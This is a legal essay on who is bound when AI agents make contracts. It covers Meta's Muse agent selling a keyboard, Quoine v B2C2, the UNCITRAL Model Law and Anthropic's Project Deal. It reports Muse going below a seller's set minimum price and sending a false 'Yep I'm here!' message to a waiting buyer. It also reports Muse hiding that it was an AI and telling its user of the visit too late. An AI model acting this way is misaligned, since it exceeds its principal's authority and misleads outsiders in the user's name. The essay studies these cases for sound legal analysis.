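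Meta and Robb at first disagreed about whether he had given permission. David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, wrote on X that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was there. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that neither Robb's screenshots nor Singleton's general remark settled the matter.

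By October the disagreement had narrowed. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he learned that the setting covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb had expected to approve visits to his building separately from replies to inquiries. He says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer.

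Both accounts can therefore be true. Muse had Robb's permission, but he did not know how much he had permitted. He and the buyer have made amends, so a court will probably never rule on the sale.

### What Robb authorized

Robb's click matters first to the agent's actual authority, which under the American Restatement depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. That authority covers acts the instruction implies and steps necessary to carry it out. The Restatement has no force in Ontario, but Ontario's case law is similar on these points.

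Since a program may have no beliefs to test, a court could imagine a person in its place. Suppose Robb had told his flatmate, "Deal with my Marketplace messages today, and this is the pickup address." The flatmate could reasonably think he was allowed to give the address to someone collecting the keyboard, because they couldn't pick it up without it. He would have less reason to think he could accept any price, although a small discount is normal on Marketplace. A sensible flatmate would also check whether Robb would be in before inviting a stranger over for the evening.

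On that comparison, Muse probably had actual authority to share the address, possibly had it for the price, and lacked it for the time of the visit. Robb's unspoken belief that Muse would check with him does not settle the question, because actual authority depends on what the principal communicated. Zehmer's defense that he was secretly joking failed for the same reason.

The difficulty is that Robb communicated so little. Someone who delegates to a flatmate explains the task in words, and both have a similar idea of what a reasonable seller wants. Robb chose between settings that Meta had written, and the setting was about sending messages. But a message can accept an offer, and nearly every sale on Marketplace is made by message. Meta describes separate checks for sending email and making purchases, but in this exchange permission to reply was enough to make a sale.

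A judge might read the same click differently depending on who was suing. If Robb sued Meta, the judge could hold the ambiguity in "Allow Always" against Meta, since courts commonly read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. That reasoning might not apply against the buyer, who never saw the setting and had no part in writing it.

Muse made a clearer mistake with another item. Robb had set a minimum price, and Muse seems to have suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press. An agent has no actual authority to do what the principal has forbidden, however sensible it might be. If Robb was bound at that price, it had to be on some ground other than actual authority.

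### What the buyer could see

Ordinarily that ground is apparent authority, which would probably bind the bicycle shop to a sale below its private minimum price. Under the Restatement, the customer must reasonably believe that the person she is dealing with has authority to act for the principal, and her belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. The keyboard's buyer held no such belief. The messages came from Robb's account in Robb's name, so he presumably thought he was writing to Robb. His negative rating also suggests this, because he blamed the seller for not coming down.

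He could not see an agent whose authority he could trust or doubt. The law has more often dealt with the reverse, where the agent is visible and the principal is hidden. In the English case *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), a pub manager bought cigars on credit although the pub's owners had forbidden it. The manager's name was over the door, and the cigar seller took him for the owner. The seller could not rely on apparent authority because he did not know the manager was acting for anyone else. The court still made the owners pay because buying cigars was within a pub manager's usual authority. Lawyers have criticized the decision ever since, and British Columbia's Court of Appeal refused to follow it in 1990.

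The Toronto buyer has a stronger case than the cigar seller, who wanted the manager's promise but tried to collect from strangers. The buyer wanted a promise from Matt Robb, and every message he received carried Robb's name. His case is more like one in which an employer gives an assistant a rubber stamp of his signature. Someone who receives a stamped letter does not have to investigate who used the stamp.

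If a hacker had taken over Robb's account and sold the keyboard, Robb would not normally have been bound by the sale. But Robb gave Muse access to the account himself. Under the Restatement's rule of estoppel, a person who carelessly causes others to believe that a transaction is made on his behalf can be liable to anyone who justifiably relies on that belief and is worse off for it. The buyer left home, and may have crossed town, because of messages that Robb had allowed Muse to send.

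Estoppel may give the buyer less than a contract would, since a judge might compensate him only for the wasted trip and not for the bargain he missed. But under the objective test of contract formation, he has a contract and can claim the bargain itself. A reasonable person who reads "yes, you can have it for that" from the seller's own account takes it as the seller's agreement, and Robb had arranged for the account to answer in his name.

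Muse could have avoided the puzzle by identifying itself as an AI agent. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, quotes a principle proposed by a group of large banks that everyone involved in a transaction should know when an AI agent is helping to make it, and for whom. He had an American friend ask Muse to look up British rubbish collection dates on a website that Loosemore runs. The site offers separate connections for software, but Muse used the ordinary web pages as a person would and did not say it was an AI agent.

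A label would not necessarily have protected Robb. A buyer who read "I'm Muse, and I'm handling this sale for Matt" would have seen an agent operating from Robb's account with his evident permission, which makes a good case for apparent authority. The label would, however, have given the buyer a reason to ask whether Robb had confirmed the visit. To protect himself on price, Robb would also have needed to publish the limit on Muse's authority, for example by stating in the listing that he approved every offer personally, which most private sellers would not think to do.

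### What the electronic-agent statutes add

Several statutes deal with contracts that a program makes. They mostly remove one possible objection, that no human being looked at the deal.

Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, 2000 fits the facts most closely, because Robb lives in Toronto and the Act expressly covers a person dealing with someone else's program. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or other electronic means, that initiates an act or responds to one without review by an individual at the time. Muse meets that definition because it replied automatically. Section 20 provides that a contract may be formed "by the interaction of an electronic agent and an individual". Robb therefore could not get out of the sale simply because he had not read the messages.

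Section 20 does not settle whose contract it is. It also does not address limits on the program's authority or cases where a person does not know he is dealing with a program.

Section 21 of the Act covers errors, but it protects an individual who is dealing with another person's electronic agent. An individual who makes a material error can avoid the transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it, and if the individual promptly reports the error and does not keep the benefit. If the buyer had typed $700 when he meant $70, section 21 might have let him avoid the sale. It does not help Robb, because the error, if there was one, was his own agent's.

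Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute. Section 14 covers contracts between two electronic agents, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and contracts between an electronic agent and an individual. For the second kind, it gives the example of an individual who takes a step they are free to refuse, knowing or having reason to know that it will cause the program to complete the transaction. The drafters were evidently thinking of people who click "buy" in an online shop.

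The Toronto buyer did not know this. That probably would not matter under UETA, because the section introduces the example with the word "including", which leaves room for other ways of making a contract. But the example shows that the drafters did not have in mind software that writes in its user's name and passes for him.

Section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act protects contracts made through a program only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the Act gives no test for deciding when it is.

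UETA goes a little further. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner. The official commentary counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. On that reading, if the sale had happened in Detroit, the messages would be Robb's because Muse was his agent. But the commentary is persuasive, not binding, and it was written in 1999, when a program that agreed to a price was following a rule someone had typed into it.

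### Whether he was bound at the lower price

If the exchange was a contract, Robb was probably bound at the lower price, whether a judge treated the replies as his own act or used estoppel to stop him from denying them. He had opened his account to software he knew would negotiate, and the buyer had no way to discover any limit on it. Only a price no sensible seller would accept should have made the buyer suspect a limit. The price Robb called "lowball" does not seem that low, since lowball offers succeed on Marketplace every day.

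The messages may not have formed a contract. Strangers who agree on a price for a used keyboard often expect to be free to back out until they exchange the keyboard for cash. The buyer may look at it and walk away, or the seller may sell to someone who arrives sooner. If both sides understood the messages that way, neither Robb nor the buyer was bound, whatever the price.

A seller in Canada would not escape a contract just because the messages were informal. In *South West Terminal v Achter Land & Cattle* (2023), a Saskatchewan judge held that a farmer had accepted a contract to sell flax when he answered a photograph of it with a thumbs-up emoji, and awarded the grain company about $82,000. The province's Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024. The decision is persuasive in Ontario, but it depended partly on the parties' earlier deals, in which the farmer had accepted contracts with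 texts as short as "yup". Robb and his buyer had no earlier deals.

Very little money is at stake. If similar used keyboards sell for $90 and Muse had agreed to $70 (both figures invented), the buyer would lose $20 by not getting the keyboard. The same setting on a Marketplace listing for a used car could cost a seller thousands.

### Approving the deal afterwards

A principal can also become bound by later ratifying an act that the agent had no authority to do. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. The principal can ratify in words, or by conduct that makes sense only if they accept the deal.

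To ratify a transaction, the principal must know the material facts and act before the other party withdraws. He must also ratify the whole transaction, so Robb could not have held the buyer to the purchase while rejecting the price.

English law also requires the agent to have claimed to act for the principal. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a dealer had permission to buy wheat for himself and a firm up to a certain price. He paid more and bought in his own name. The firm approved the purchase the next day, then changed its mind and refused the wheat. The House of Lords held that the firm was not liable, because it could not ratify a purchase from a seller who had never heard of it. Muse sent its messages in Robb's name, so this rule would not have stopped him from ratifying.

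Robb does not seem to have ratified what Muse did. Muse offered the buyer another visit, but an agent can't ratify its own unauthorized act on its principal's behalf. Robb told Muse never again to agree to a pickup without checking with him, which is closer to rejection than approval, though he said it to the software and not to the buyer. The sale did not go ahead, and the buyer had arguably withdrawn by 9:38 anyway, by leaving and posting a bad rating.

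Other users face a greater risk from staying silent. A personal agent should report every deal promptly, but a user who reads the report and lets the buyer set out will have trouble arguing later that he never agreed.

### "Yep I'm here!"

The false reply raises a different problem from the price because it was a statement of fact, not a promise. Muse sent it after the buyer had agreed to the price and made the trip, so it could not have led him into a contract or given him grounds to cancel one. It did waste his time, since he had already been waiting for twelve minutes when it came and stayed another eleven before leaving.

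Air Canada had to pay for a careless false statement because it owed its customer a duty of care. A court might hesitate to find such a duty between a private buyer and seller of a keyboard, and eleven minutes is hardly a loss. Robb could not have committed fraud, because he didn't know anybody was downstairs.

Robb pointed out that the buyer might have turned up at the home of "someone more vulnerable". Suppose the reply had been "Yep, come on up, the door's open", and the buyer had walked in on someone else who lived there. The deployer would be the easiest person to sue, since the words came from his account. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful statement if the agent made it with apparent authority, and answering "are you home?" is part of handling a pickup. As before, the hidden agent complicates this argument, and the rubber stamp is the better comparison.

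Meta looks more responsible for the false reply than for the price, though. Robb had chosen to let Muse negotiate and had supplied the address, but nothing he did called for a statement about where he was. Muse later called the message an automatic reply and added, "which is on me". But legal responsibility has to fall on either Robb or Meta, which built a system able to send such a reply without checking.

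| What Muse did | Robb's permission | Who answers to the buyer | Robb's case against Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave out the address | Probably covered by "Allow Always" | Nobody; the buyer was not wronged | Depends on whether the prompt was clear enough |
| Agreed to a low price | Doubtful for the keyboard | Robb, if there was a contract | Weak without an instruction; strong where Muse went below a set minimum |
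| Wrote "Yep I'm here!" | None | Robb, though for a trivial loss | The best of the three |

Privacy law may be a better route than contract for the address. Under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy statute, a person's consent to the disclosure of personal information is valid only if such a person could reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of the disclosure. Singleton's finding that no privacy control had failed does not establish that the consent was valid. The controls may have worked as Meta designed them while a technology reviewer failed to understand what they allowed. If he did not understand, it is hard to be confident that an ordinary user would.

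### Why Meta is not the seller

The buyer could not have sued Meta for the keyboard. Meta did not own it, and nobody reading the messages would have thought that Meta was promising it. Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, which Ontario has not enacted, would also attribute the program's actions to Robb, as the person who used it.

Under the Restatement, a person who claims to act for someone else implicitly promises the other side that he has the authority to do so, and is liable if he doesn't. Muse can't make that promise, so the buyer would have to argue that Meta made it. Meta resembles an intermediary in some ways, since its model wrote the messages on Meta's computers. But no Meta employee took part, and Robb had switched the program on, so most judges would probably treat Meta as the supplier of Robb's software.

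The supplier's duties to its user depend largely on the terms of service, which the supplier writes. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that after Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it made users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. Such a term applies between the company and its users. It doesn't bind a stranger whom the agent harms, unless the stranger accepted it too.

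Regulators can change how liability for an agent's mistakes is divided between the company and the user. Muse reached Britain in November 2026 after Meta had revised its terms in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The authority did not specify which clauses had changed. Bambridge (2026), in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, compared the terms for Politico and found that Meta will be responsible for more of Muse's mistakes in Britain than in the United States. An American user could therefore bear more of the loss from the same mistake than a British user.

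### The duties of a legal agent

Authority concerns the principal and the outside world. Agency law also governs the relationship between principal and agent, and much of Robb's complaint belongs there. A human agent owes the principal these main duties under the Restatement:

- to act loyally for the principal's benefit, and not for the agent's own or another's;
- to stay within actual authority and follow lawful instructions;
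- to act with the care and competence normal for such work;
- to pass on information the principal would want; and
- to keep the principal's confidences and account for money and property.

Muse did badly on at least three of these. It ignored a minimum price on the other item and sent a false reply about Robb's whereabouts. It also told him about the visit only after the visitor had left, when a text at 9:15 might have saved the evening.

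There is no evidence that Muse was disloyal, but disloyalty is possible because Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace. If Meta preferred many quick sales, a slightly low price might suit it better than it suited the seller, and no individual seller could tell. A human agent with such a conflict would have to disclose it and get the principal's consent. Otherwise the principal could claim the agent's profit and refuse to pay a commission.

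Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks the main weakness of the analogy is that software can't pay damages or lose a commission. His *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents still identify the right problems. An agent knows things its principal does not, has discretion to fill gaps in its instructions, may not be loyal, and may delegate to others. The Toronto sale involved all of these except delegation, though Constantin reports that Meta has been testing human callers who work behind Muse.

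Kolt is much less hopeful about the usual remedies. Principals control human agents by paying them for good results, watching them, and punishing them when they cheat. Muse does not work for pay. Robb could have watched it by reading each message before it went out, but then delegating the messages would have saved him little effort. He did punish it by largely disconnecting it from his apps, which is the closest a user can come to firing it. Kolt would build new arrangements on three principles: inclusivity, so that AI agents serve more than their users' interests; visibility, so that outsiders can see what the agents are doing; and liability, so that someone answers for the harm.

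Desai and Riedl expect more from engineering. In an earlier article, *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue that software can control other software more reliably than rules control people, because one program reaches another through an interface that can refuse a request. The Toronto sale fits their argument because Meta controls both Muse and Marketplace, so it could block an address from going out until the user taps "yes". If properly built, that block would apply every time, whereas the flatmate might forget to ask.

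Their approach works less well for the price. Muse accepted the offer in ordinary words, so a filter has to recognize that "sure, that works" is a sale while "sure, it works on a Mac" is an answer to a question. Current models can usually tell the two apart, but rare errors across millions of users would still cause many unwanted sales. Engineering also doesn't settle who pays when a filter fails. Meta had built approval steps into Muse, but none of them applied when it accepted the offer.

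Under DeMott's view that a program is only an instrument, Robb is bound as if he had typed the messages himself. This is the best answer to the buyer's claim because it doesn't require a visible agent and puts the risk on the person who chose the program. It helps Robb less against Meta. Under the law on defective products and services, the test would be whether Muse worked as a buyer of such software could expect, but Meta's model, unlike a typewriter, composed the messages. A legal agent's duties are closer to what a user expects from a program sold as a personal assistant, even if the user can enforce them only through a contract with the company.

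### Whose permission the agent carries

An AI agent that acts on its user's instructions, as an instrument or stand-in, might seem to have the user's permissions. Perplexity, an AI search company, made this argument when Amazon sued it in November 2025 for letting its Comet browser shop in customers' Amazon accounts.

In March 2026 a federal trial judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop, finding strong evidence that Comet had entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month. Neither ruling was a final decision on the merits. Amazon has since blocked Muse too and, according to Loosemore, publicly cited Muse's lack of transparency.

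If a program inherits its customer's permission because it is doing the customer's errand, as Perplexity argues, it should lose that permission when it starts serving somebody else. An American appeals court applied this idea to a human employee in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006). Jacob Citrin had decided to leave his employer and compete with it, and he erased the files on his work laptop. The court held that his disloyalty had ended his agency, and with it his permission to use the laptop. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that reasoning in 2009, holding that an employee's permission depends on what the employer has allowed, not on the employee's loyalty.

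The limit is attractive but hard to apply to a program. If Muse had answered Robb's buyer while also copying Robb's contacts to improve Meta's advertising, only the first task would have been for Robb, and a website could not tell which task it was seeing.

The buyer of a keyboard does not need to know whether the seller's agent is loyal. Under the ordinary rules, an agent's secret disloyalty does not defeat the rights of an outsider who dealt with it in good faith. If Muse had favored quick sales over Robb's interests, Robb would have had a complaint against Meta, but the buyer's purchase could still have stood.

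## A contract between two trading programs: Quoine v B2C2

On the night of April 19, 2017, software on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore made 13 sales while nobody on either side was watching. The seller, a trading firm called B2C2, received about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the sales the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading authority on mistakes in contracts that programs make with each other. It binds lower courts in Singapore and is persuasive in other common-law countries. Four judges held that the sales were valid. The fifth, Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, would have let Quoine cancel them.

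### How a password change moved the price

Customers on Quoine's exchange could trade one cryptocurrency for another, in this case ether for bitcoin. Quoine also traded there itself so that customers could always find a buyer or seller, and its technical chief estimated that it did about 98% of this kind of trading. A Quoine program set the company's offers using prices it collected from other exchanges.

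B2C2 traded through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. It calculated each price from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Boonen realized that the software would stop if it had too few offers, so he added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was around 0.04 bitcoin.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 13, 2017 | Quoine changes the passwords on several systems but forgets to update its pricing program, which loses access to outside prices and stops making new offers. The error message that would have reported this was switched off. |
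| April 13–19 | Customers gradually use up the offers that remain. |
| April 19, around midnight | The exchange's software calculates that two customers who had borrowed ether, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, can no longer cover their loans. It buys ether for them at the best available price, which is now B2C2's fallback price. |
| April 20, 6:15 a.m. | Boonen emails Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asks for an urgent call. |
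| Later on April 20 | Quoine cancels all 13 trades. |

B2C2 had received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. With bitcoin at roughly US$1,200, the difference was about US$3.7 million. The software had sold some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned about 13.5, because nobody had designed it to check whether a customer had enough bitcoin to sell.

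### Quoine's terms and the making of the contract

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine relied instead on a risk statement it had put on its website four weeks before the trades, which mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value". The judges held that this statement had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had not told users that its terms had changed and the page looked like an ordinary summary of risks. A deployer that wants the right to undo its AI agent's mistakes should therefore state that right where the other side will see it before dealing.

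Quoine was left arguing that the sales themselves were invalid because neither B2C2 nor Pulsar had known that there would be a contract, or on what terms. The judges did not think this mattered. They relied on a 2007 English case in which insurers' software had issued policies automatically under criteria the insurers had set, and the court held the insurers to policies they did not yet know about. In the same way, a contract arose on the exchange as soon as one program accepted the other's offer. The electronic-agent statutes in the US and Canada support the same result, but the Singapore judges reached it through ordinary contract law.

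### Unilateral mistake

A unilateral mistake is one that only one side makes. It normally doesn't affect the contract, because the other side may take an offer at face value, unless that side knows about the mistake. For example, a buyer who realizes that an offer states the wrong price can't accept it and hold the seller to it.

Singapore has two versions of this rule. At common law, the contract is void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a body of principles that judges developed to correct harsh results, the contract is voidable if the other side ought to have known of it and behaved unconscionably. English courts probably recognize only the common-law version.

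The main precedent was *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), in which a website offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66. Six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them, and the court found that they knew the price was wrong. Judges can infer such knowledge from what a reasonable person would have realized, and they treat people who deliberately ignore the obvious as if they knew it.

At common law, the mistake must also be about a term of the contract, not just the circumstances in which the contract was made. In a 2008 English case, a company settled a shipping claim after using the wrong date for when the ship finished unloading. The other side noticed the mistake and said nothing. The settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms.

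The majority rejected Quoine's common-law argument because Pulsar's mistake was to assume that the exchange would keep working properly. The exchange's software had placed orders to buy ether at the best available price, and it bought at that price. This reasoning is convincing for an order with no price limit. It would be less convincing if a faulty program had set the wrong price, because the offer would then contain the error.

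### The majority: what the programmer knew

The judges left open whether equity might also cover mistakes about circumstances, so they went on to ask whether B2C2 had known of the mistake. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academics quoted in the judgment, had pointed out that if nobody at a firm knows its program is making a contract, nobody there can know that the other side is mistaken, and the doctrine could never be used against the firm. They thought that could not be right, but they also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake.

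In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court looked at what the programmer knew, and the majority on appeal agreed with that approach. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer wrote it to do, so a court can work backwards from the output to what the programmer had in mind.

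The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. His knowledge could count against B2C2 even if he had not foreseen the actual accident. Anything he learned later, up to the moment of the contract, also counted. If he had noticed on April 18 that Quoine's offers were dwindling and had left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost.

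The evidence favored Boonen. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. The majority also treated his email as a sign of innocence, because someone who had set a trap would have been unlikely to report the trades at 6:15 in the morning.

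### Lord Mance: what an honest trader would have seen

Lord Mance agreed that the common-law rule did not apply, but he would have allowed cancellation in equity because the mistake was just as fundamental as one about a term. He thought the court should ask whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have seen these trades as the result of a serious error. Boonen's email showed what he had thought. His firm was connected to 15 exchanges, so he could quickly see that nothing extraordinary had happened in the wider market.

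Lord Mance objected mainly that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, long before the trades, that nobody could ever accept his fallback price except by mistake, so a programmer who could imagine one freak market event that would justify the price was safe. When people trade face to face, a court looks at the state of the market at the time. Lord Mance, who wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," saw no reason to ignore it because the parties had used computers.

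He would have made the trades voidable, not void, so that a court could refuse to cancel them if an innocent buyer had since acquired the bitcoin. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of it on nine other exchanges before Quoine acted, but nobody argued that this should prevent cancellation. He gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness, because the same trades could have followed from an accident, such as a mouse eating through a cable.

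### Certainty against windfalls

The majority's best argument is that the traders chose to trade through programs on an exchange where filled orders were final, and did not ask for a chance to review each trade. A court that cancels a trade afterwards gives the losing side a review it never bargained for. Lord Mance's test is also easy to apply at 250 times the market rate but much harder at twice the rate, because prices can double or halve in a panic, and every trader who lost money that way would have a reason to call it an error.

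The majority's approach has the weakness of favoring programmers who don't think ahead. Boonen's evidence helped B2C2 partly because it showed he had not considered who might accept his price. A court can still ask what a programmer ought to have foreseen, but to grant relief in equity it must also find unconscionable conduct, and inattention would rarely qualify.

Lord Mance's approach has a different problem. A person may recognize a mistake only the morning after making a contract, and knowledge gained later normally doesn't count. He replied that it is unconscionable to keep a windfall after realizing it came from a major error. Applied generally, that principle would unsettle many ordinary bargains. It is easier to defend when no person saw the contract being made, because nobody had any knowledge at that moment for a court to examine.

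The majority's result at least put the loss on Quoine, which had caused the fault. Quoine had to compensate B2C2, but the trial judge had refused to make it hand over the bitcoin because the price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

### When nobody wrote the answer

The majority said the deterministic nature of B2C2's software was significant to its analysis. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

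An AI agent built on a language model may answer the same message differently on different days. An engineer can remove most of this randomness by making the model always pick its most likely next word. The larger problem is that a court still could not trace the agent's replies to a programmer's decision, because nobody chooses each price a shopping agent will accept the way Boonen chose the number 10.

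The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, makes a similar distinction in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The paper explains that people supply the rules for older systems, whereas machine-learning models learn from data, and even their developers struggle to explain a particular output. According to the law firm Wiggin, the paper also discusses how hard it can be to prove the knowledge that many legal claims require. Proving scienter (the required mental state) in fraud poses a similar problem.

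The paper proposes no reforms and has no legal force. Holder and McDonald note that the Commission had already acknowledged, in a 2021 report on smart contracts, that truly autonomous systems raise new questions about whose intention counts. A newer project, described in Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, concerns decisions by public bodies, so it is unlikely to answer those questions.

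With an AI agent, it is also unclear who the programmer is. One company trains the model, another may build the agent, and the user tells it what to buy. The company that trained the model knows nothing about the purchase. The majority also counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which suggests a better candidate. For a shopping agent, that person is most naturally the user. A court could look at her instructions, the limits she set and anything she learned before the agent bought.

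Much of *Quoine* therefore still applies to AI agents. People who choose to deal through programs can be bound by contracts they haven't seen, and a user who discovers that her agent exploits other people's errors can't safely leave it running. But a court can no longer infer what a person intended from what the program did.

An AI agent's logs could fill part of the gap. Suppose the log of a purchase contains the words "price looks like an error, buying now". If the agent is a tool, it has no knowledge, and the log is evidence only of what the user could have found out. If it is like a legal agent, the user is worse off, because the law generally treats principals as knowing what their agents learn in the course of their work. The tool theory would let the user benefit from the purchase without being treated as knowing what makes it unfair, which is the kind of immunity that Low and Mik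 criticized.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The UNCITRAL Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic automated systems (Article 1). Article 5 leads to the same result as *Quoine* on contract formation. The article removes only the objection that no person reviewed the deal, so a contract can still fail because of a mistake.

Article 7 attributes a program's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text lists facts that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user does not need to know about each action the system takes. Attribution could have been disputed in the Singapore case, because Quoine's software placed the orders for Pulsar and Tomita. The judges treated those two customers as the buyers. Article 7 could lead to the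 same result, since the guide accepts a platform's rules as an agreement on attribution.

The drafters also considered a rule on state of mind. One suggestion, which is close to the majority's approach, was to look at how someone had designed the system and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. The drafters decided to leave the matter to judges.

Article 8 deals with unexpected outputs by asking what each side could have expected. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, one party cannot rely on an action by the other's system if two conditions are met:

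- the party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

This is more generous than Singapore's law because it requires neither a mistake about a term nor unconscionable conduct. It covers programming errors as well as surprising results from systems that work as designed.

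Even so, Article 8 might not have helped Quoine. Pulsar could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, so the first condition was probably met. The second depends on what a reasonable person in B2C2's situation would have known, but nobody at B2C2 was watching. The answer would match Lord Mance's if the reasonable person is assumed to be at a screen, and would be closer to the majority's if that person is assumed to be as unaware as Boonen was. The exchange's rule that filled orders were irreversible might also count as an agreement to the contrary.

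Article 8 is optional. Some participants in the drafting thought a separate rule was unnecessary and worried that it could interfere with national contract law. Article 10, which is not optional, prevents a party from excusing a failure to perform a contract solely on the ground that it used an automated system.

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL adopted it on July 11, 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, and that a new Commonwealth text is meant to help countries adopt the later model laws.

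### An AI buying agent and a $29 electric bicycle

Suppose the bicycle shop lets a program set its prices, and one night the program misplaces a decimal point and lists a $2,900 electric bicycle at $29. A customer has told her AI agent to find that model at the best price under $3,000. At 3 a.m., while she and the shop's owner are asleep, the agent finds the listing, buys the bicycle and receives a confirmation. In the morning the owner refuses to deliver it.

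The case would be simple if the customer had found the listing herself. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes Chris Bakke's joke about buying a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 from a chatbot, which added "no takesies backsies". Bakke obviously knew that a new car does not cost a dollar, so nobody needed to ask what a program knew.

The bicycle customer knew nothing until she woke up. The shop's offer stated the wrong price, so its mistake, unlike Pulsar's, was about a term of the contract. The outcome depends on whose knowledge the court considers and, in the second column, also on what she told her agent to do.

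| Approach | She told it to find the best price | She told it to hunt for pricing errors |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority | The sale probably stands, because she did not know of the error or plan to exploit one | The sale is void, because she set out to exploit mistakes |
| Lord Mance | The shop can cancel, because any honest buyer would see the error | The shop can cancel |
| Article 8 of the Model Law | She probably cannot rely on the price, if the court asks what an alert buyer would have known | She cannot rely on the price |
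| American Restatement | The shop can probably cancel | The shop can cancel |

The majority's answer in the first column is hard to accept, because a customer would lose the bicycle if she clicked "buy" at $29 herself but keep it if software clicked for her while she slept. The shop could argue that she should have foreseen that an agent looking for the lowest price would find errors, but in equity it would also need to prove unconscionable conduct. A Singapore court could avoid this result by limiting *Quoine* to deterministic programs, or by treating anyone who sends an agent shopping as knowing what a reasonable person reading the same page would have realized.

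American courts may not need to decide whose knowledge counts. Under the Restatement, a court can release the shop from a grossly one-sided sale even if the customer had no reason to know of the mistake, and selling a $2,900 bicycle for $29 probably qualifies. The shop's main risk is that a judge might hold it responsible for the mistake because it let a program set prices and didn't check them.

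Lord Mance's approach works better for shoppers than the majority's does. Professional traders can agree in advance that every trade is final, and they have programmers whose intentions a court can examine. A customer who asks an AI agent to buy a bicycle has not accepted the same risks, and if the shop cancels and refunds the $29 she paid, she loses only the bargain.

A customer whose own agent overpays has much less legal protection. Gilbert + Tobin cite a study in which AI agents shopping for phones paid well over the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, a rate that rose towards 20% when the budget was mid-range. Some paid more than the retail price even though they had the correct price. The seller usually sees only a willing buyer, so it has no reason to suspect a mistake. Unless the price was absurd, the customer would have to complain to the company that supplied the agent.

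## AI agents on both sides: Anthropic's Project Deal

The programs in *Quoine* traded at prices that followed from rules a person had written. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which AI agents built on its Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings, negotiating the prices themselves in ordinary English. Nobody approved a sale before the agents agreed to it.

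Anthropic published its own account, *Project Deal* (2026), on April 24. The company set out to study commerce, not law, but the experiment is useful for thinking about consent because no human bargained on either side.

### How the market worked

Anthropic recruited 69 people from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. It paid them afterwards by gift card, adding what their agent had earned and subtracting what it had spent. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into the agent's instructions. One volunteer, Rowan, asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent bargained in that style.

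The agents traded in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The volunteers could not intervene. Anthropic says it does not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Four versions of the market ran at once:

| Market | Model behind each agent | Could volunteers watch it? | Did goods change hands? |
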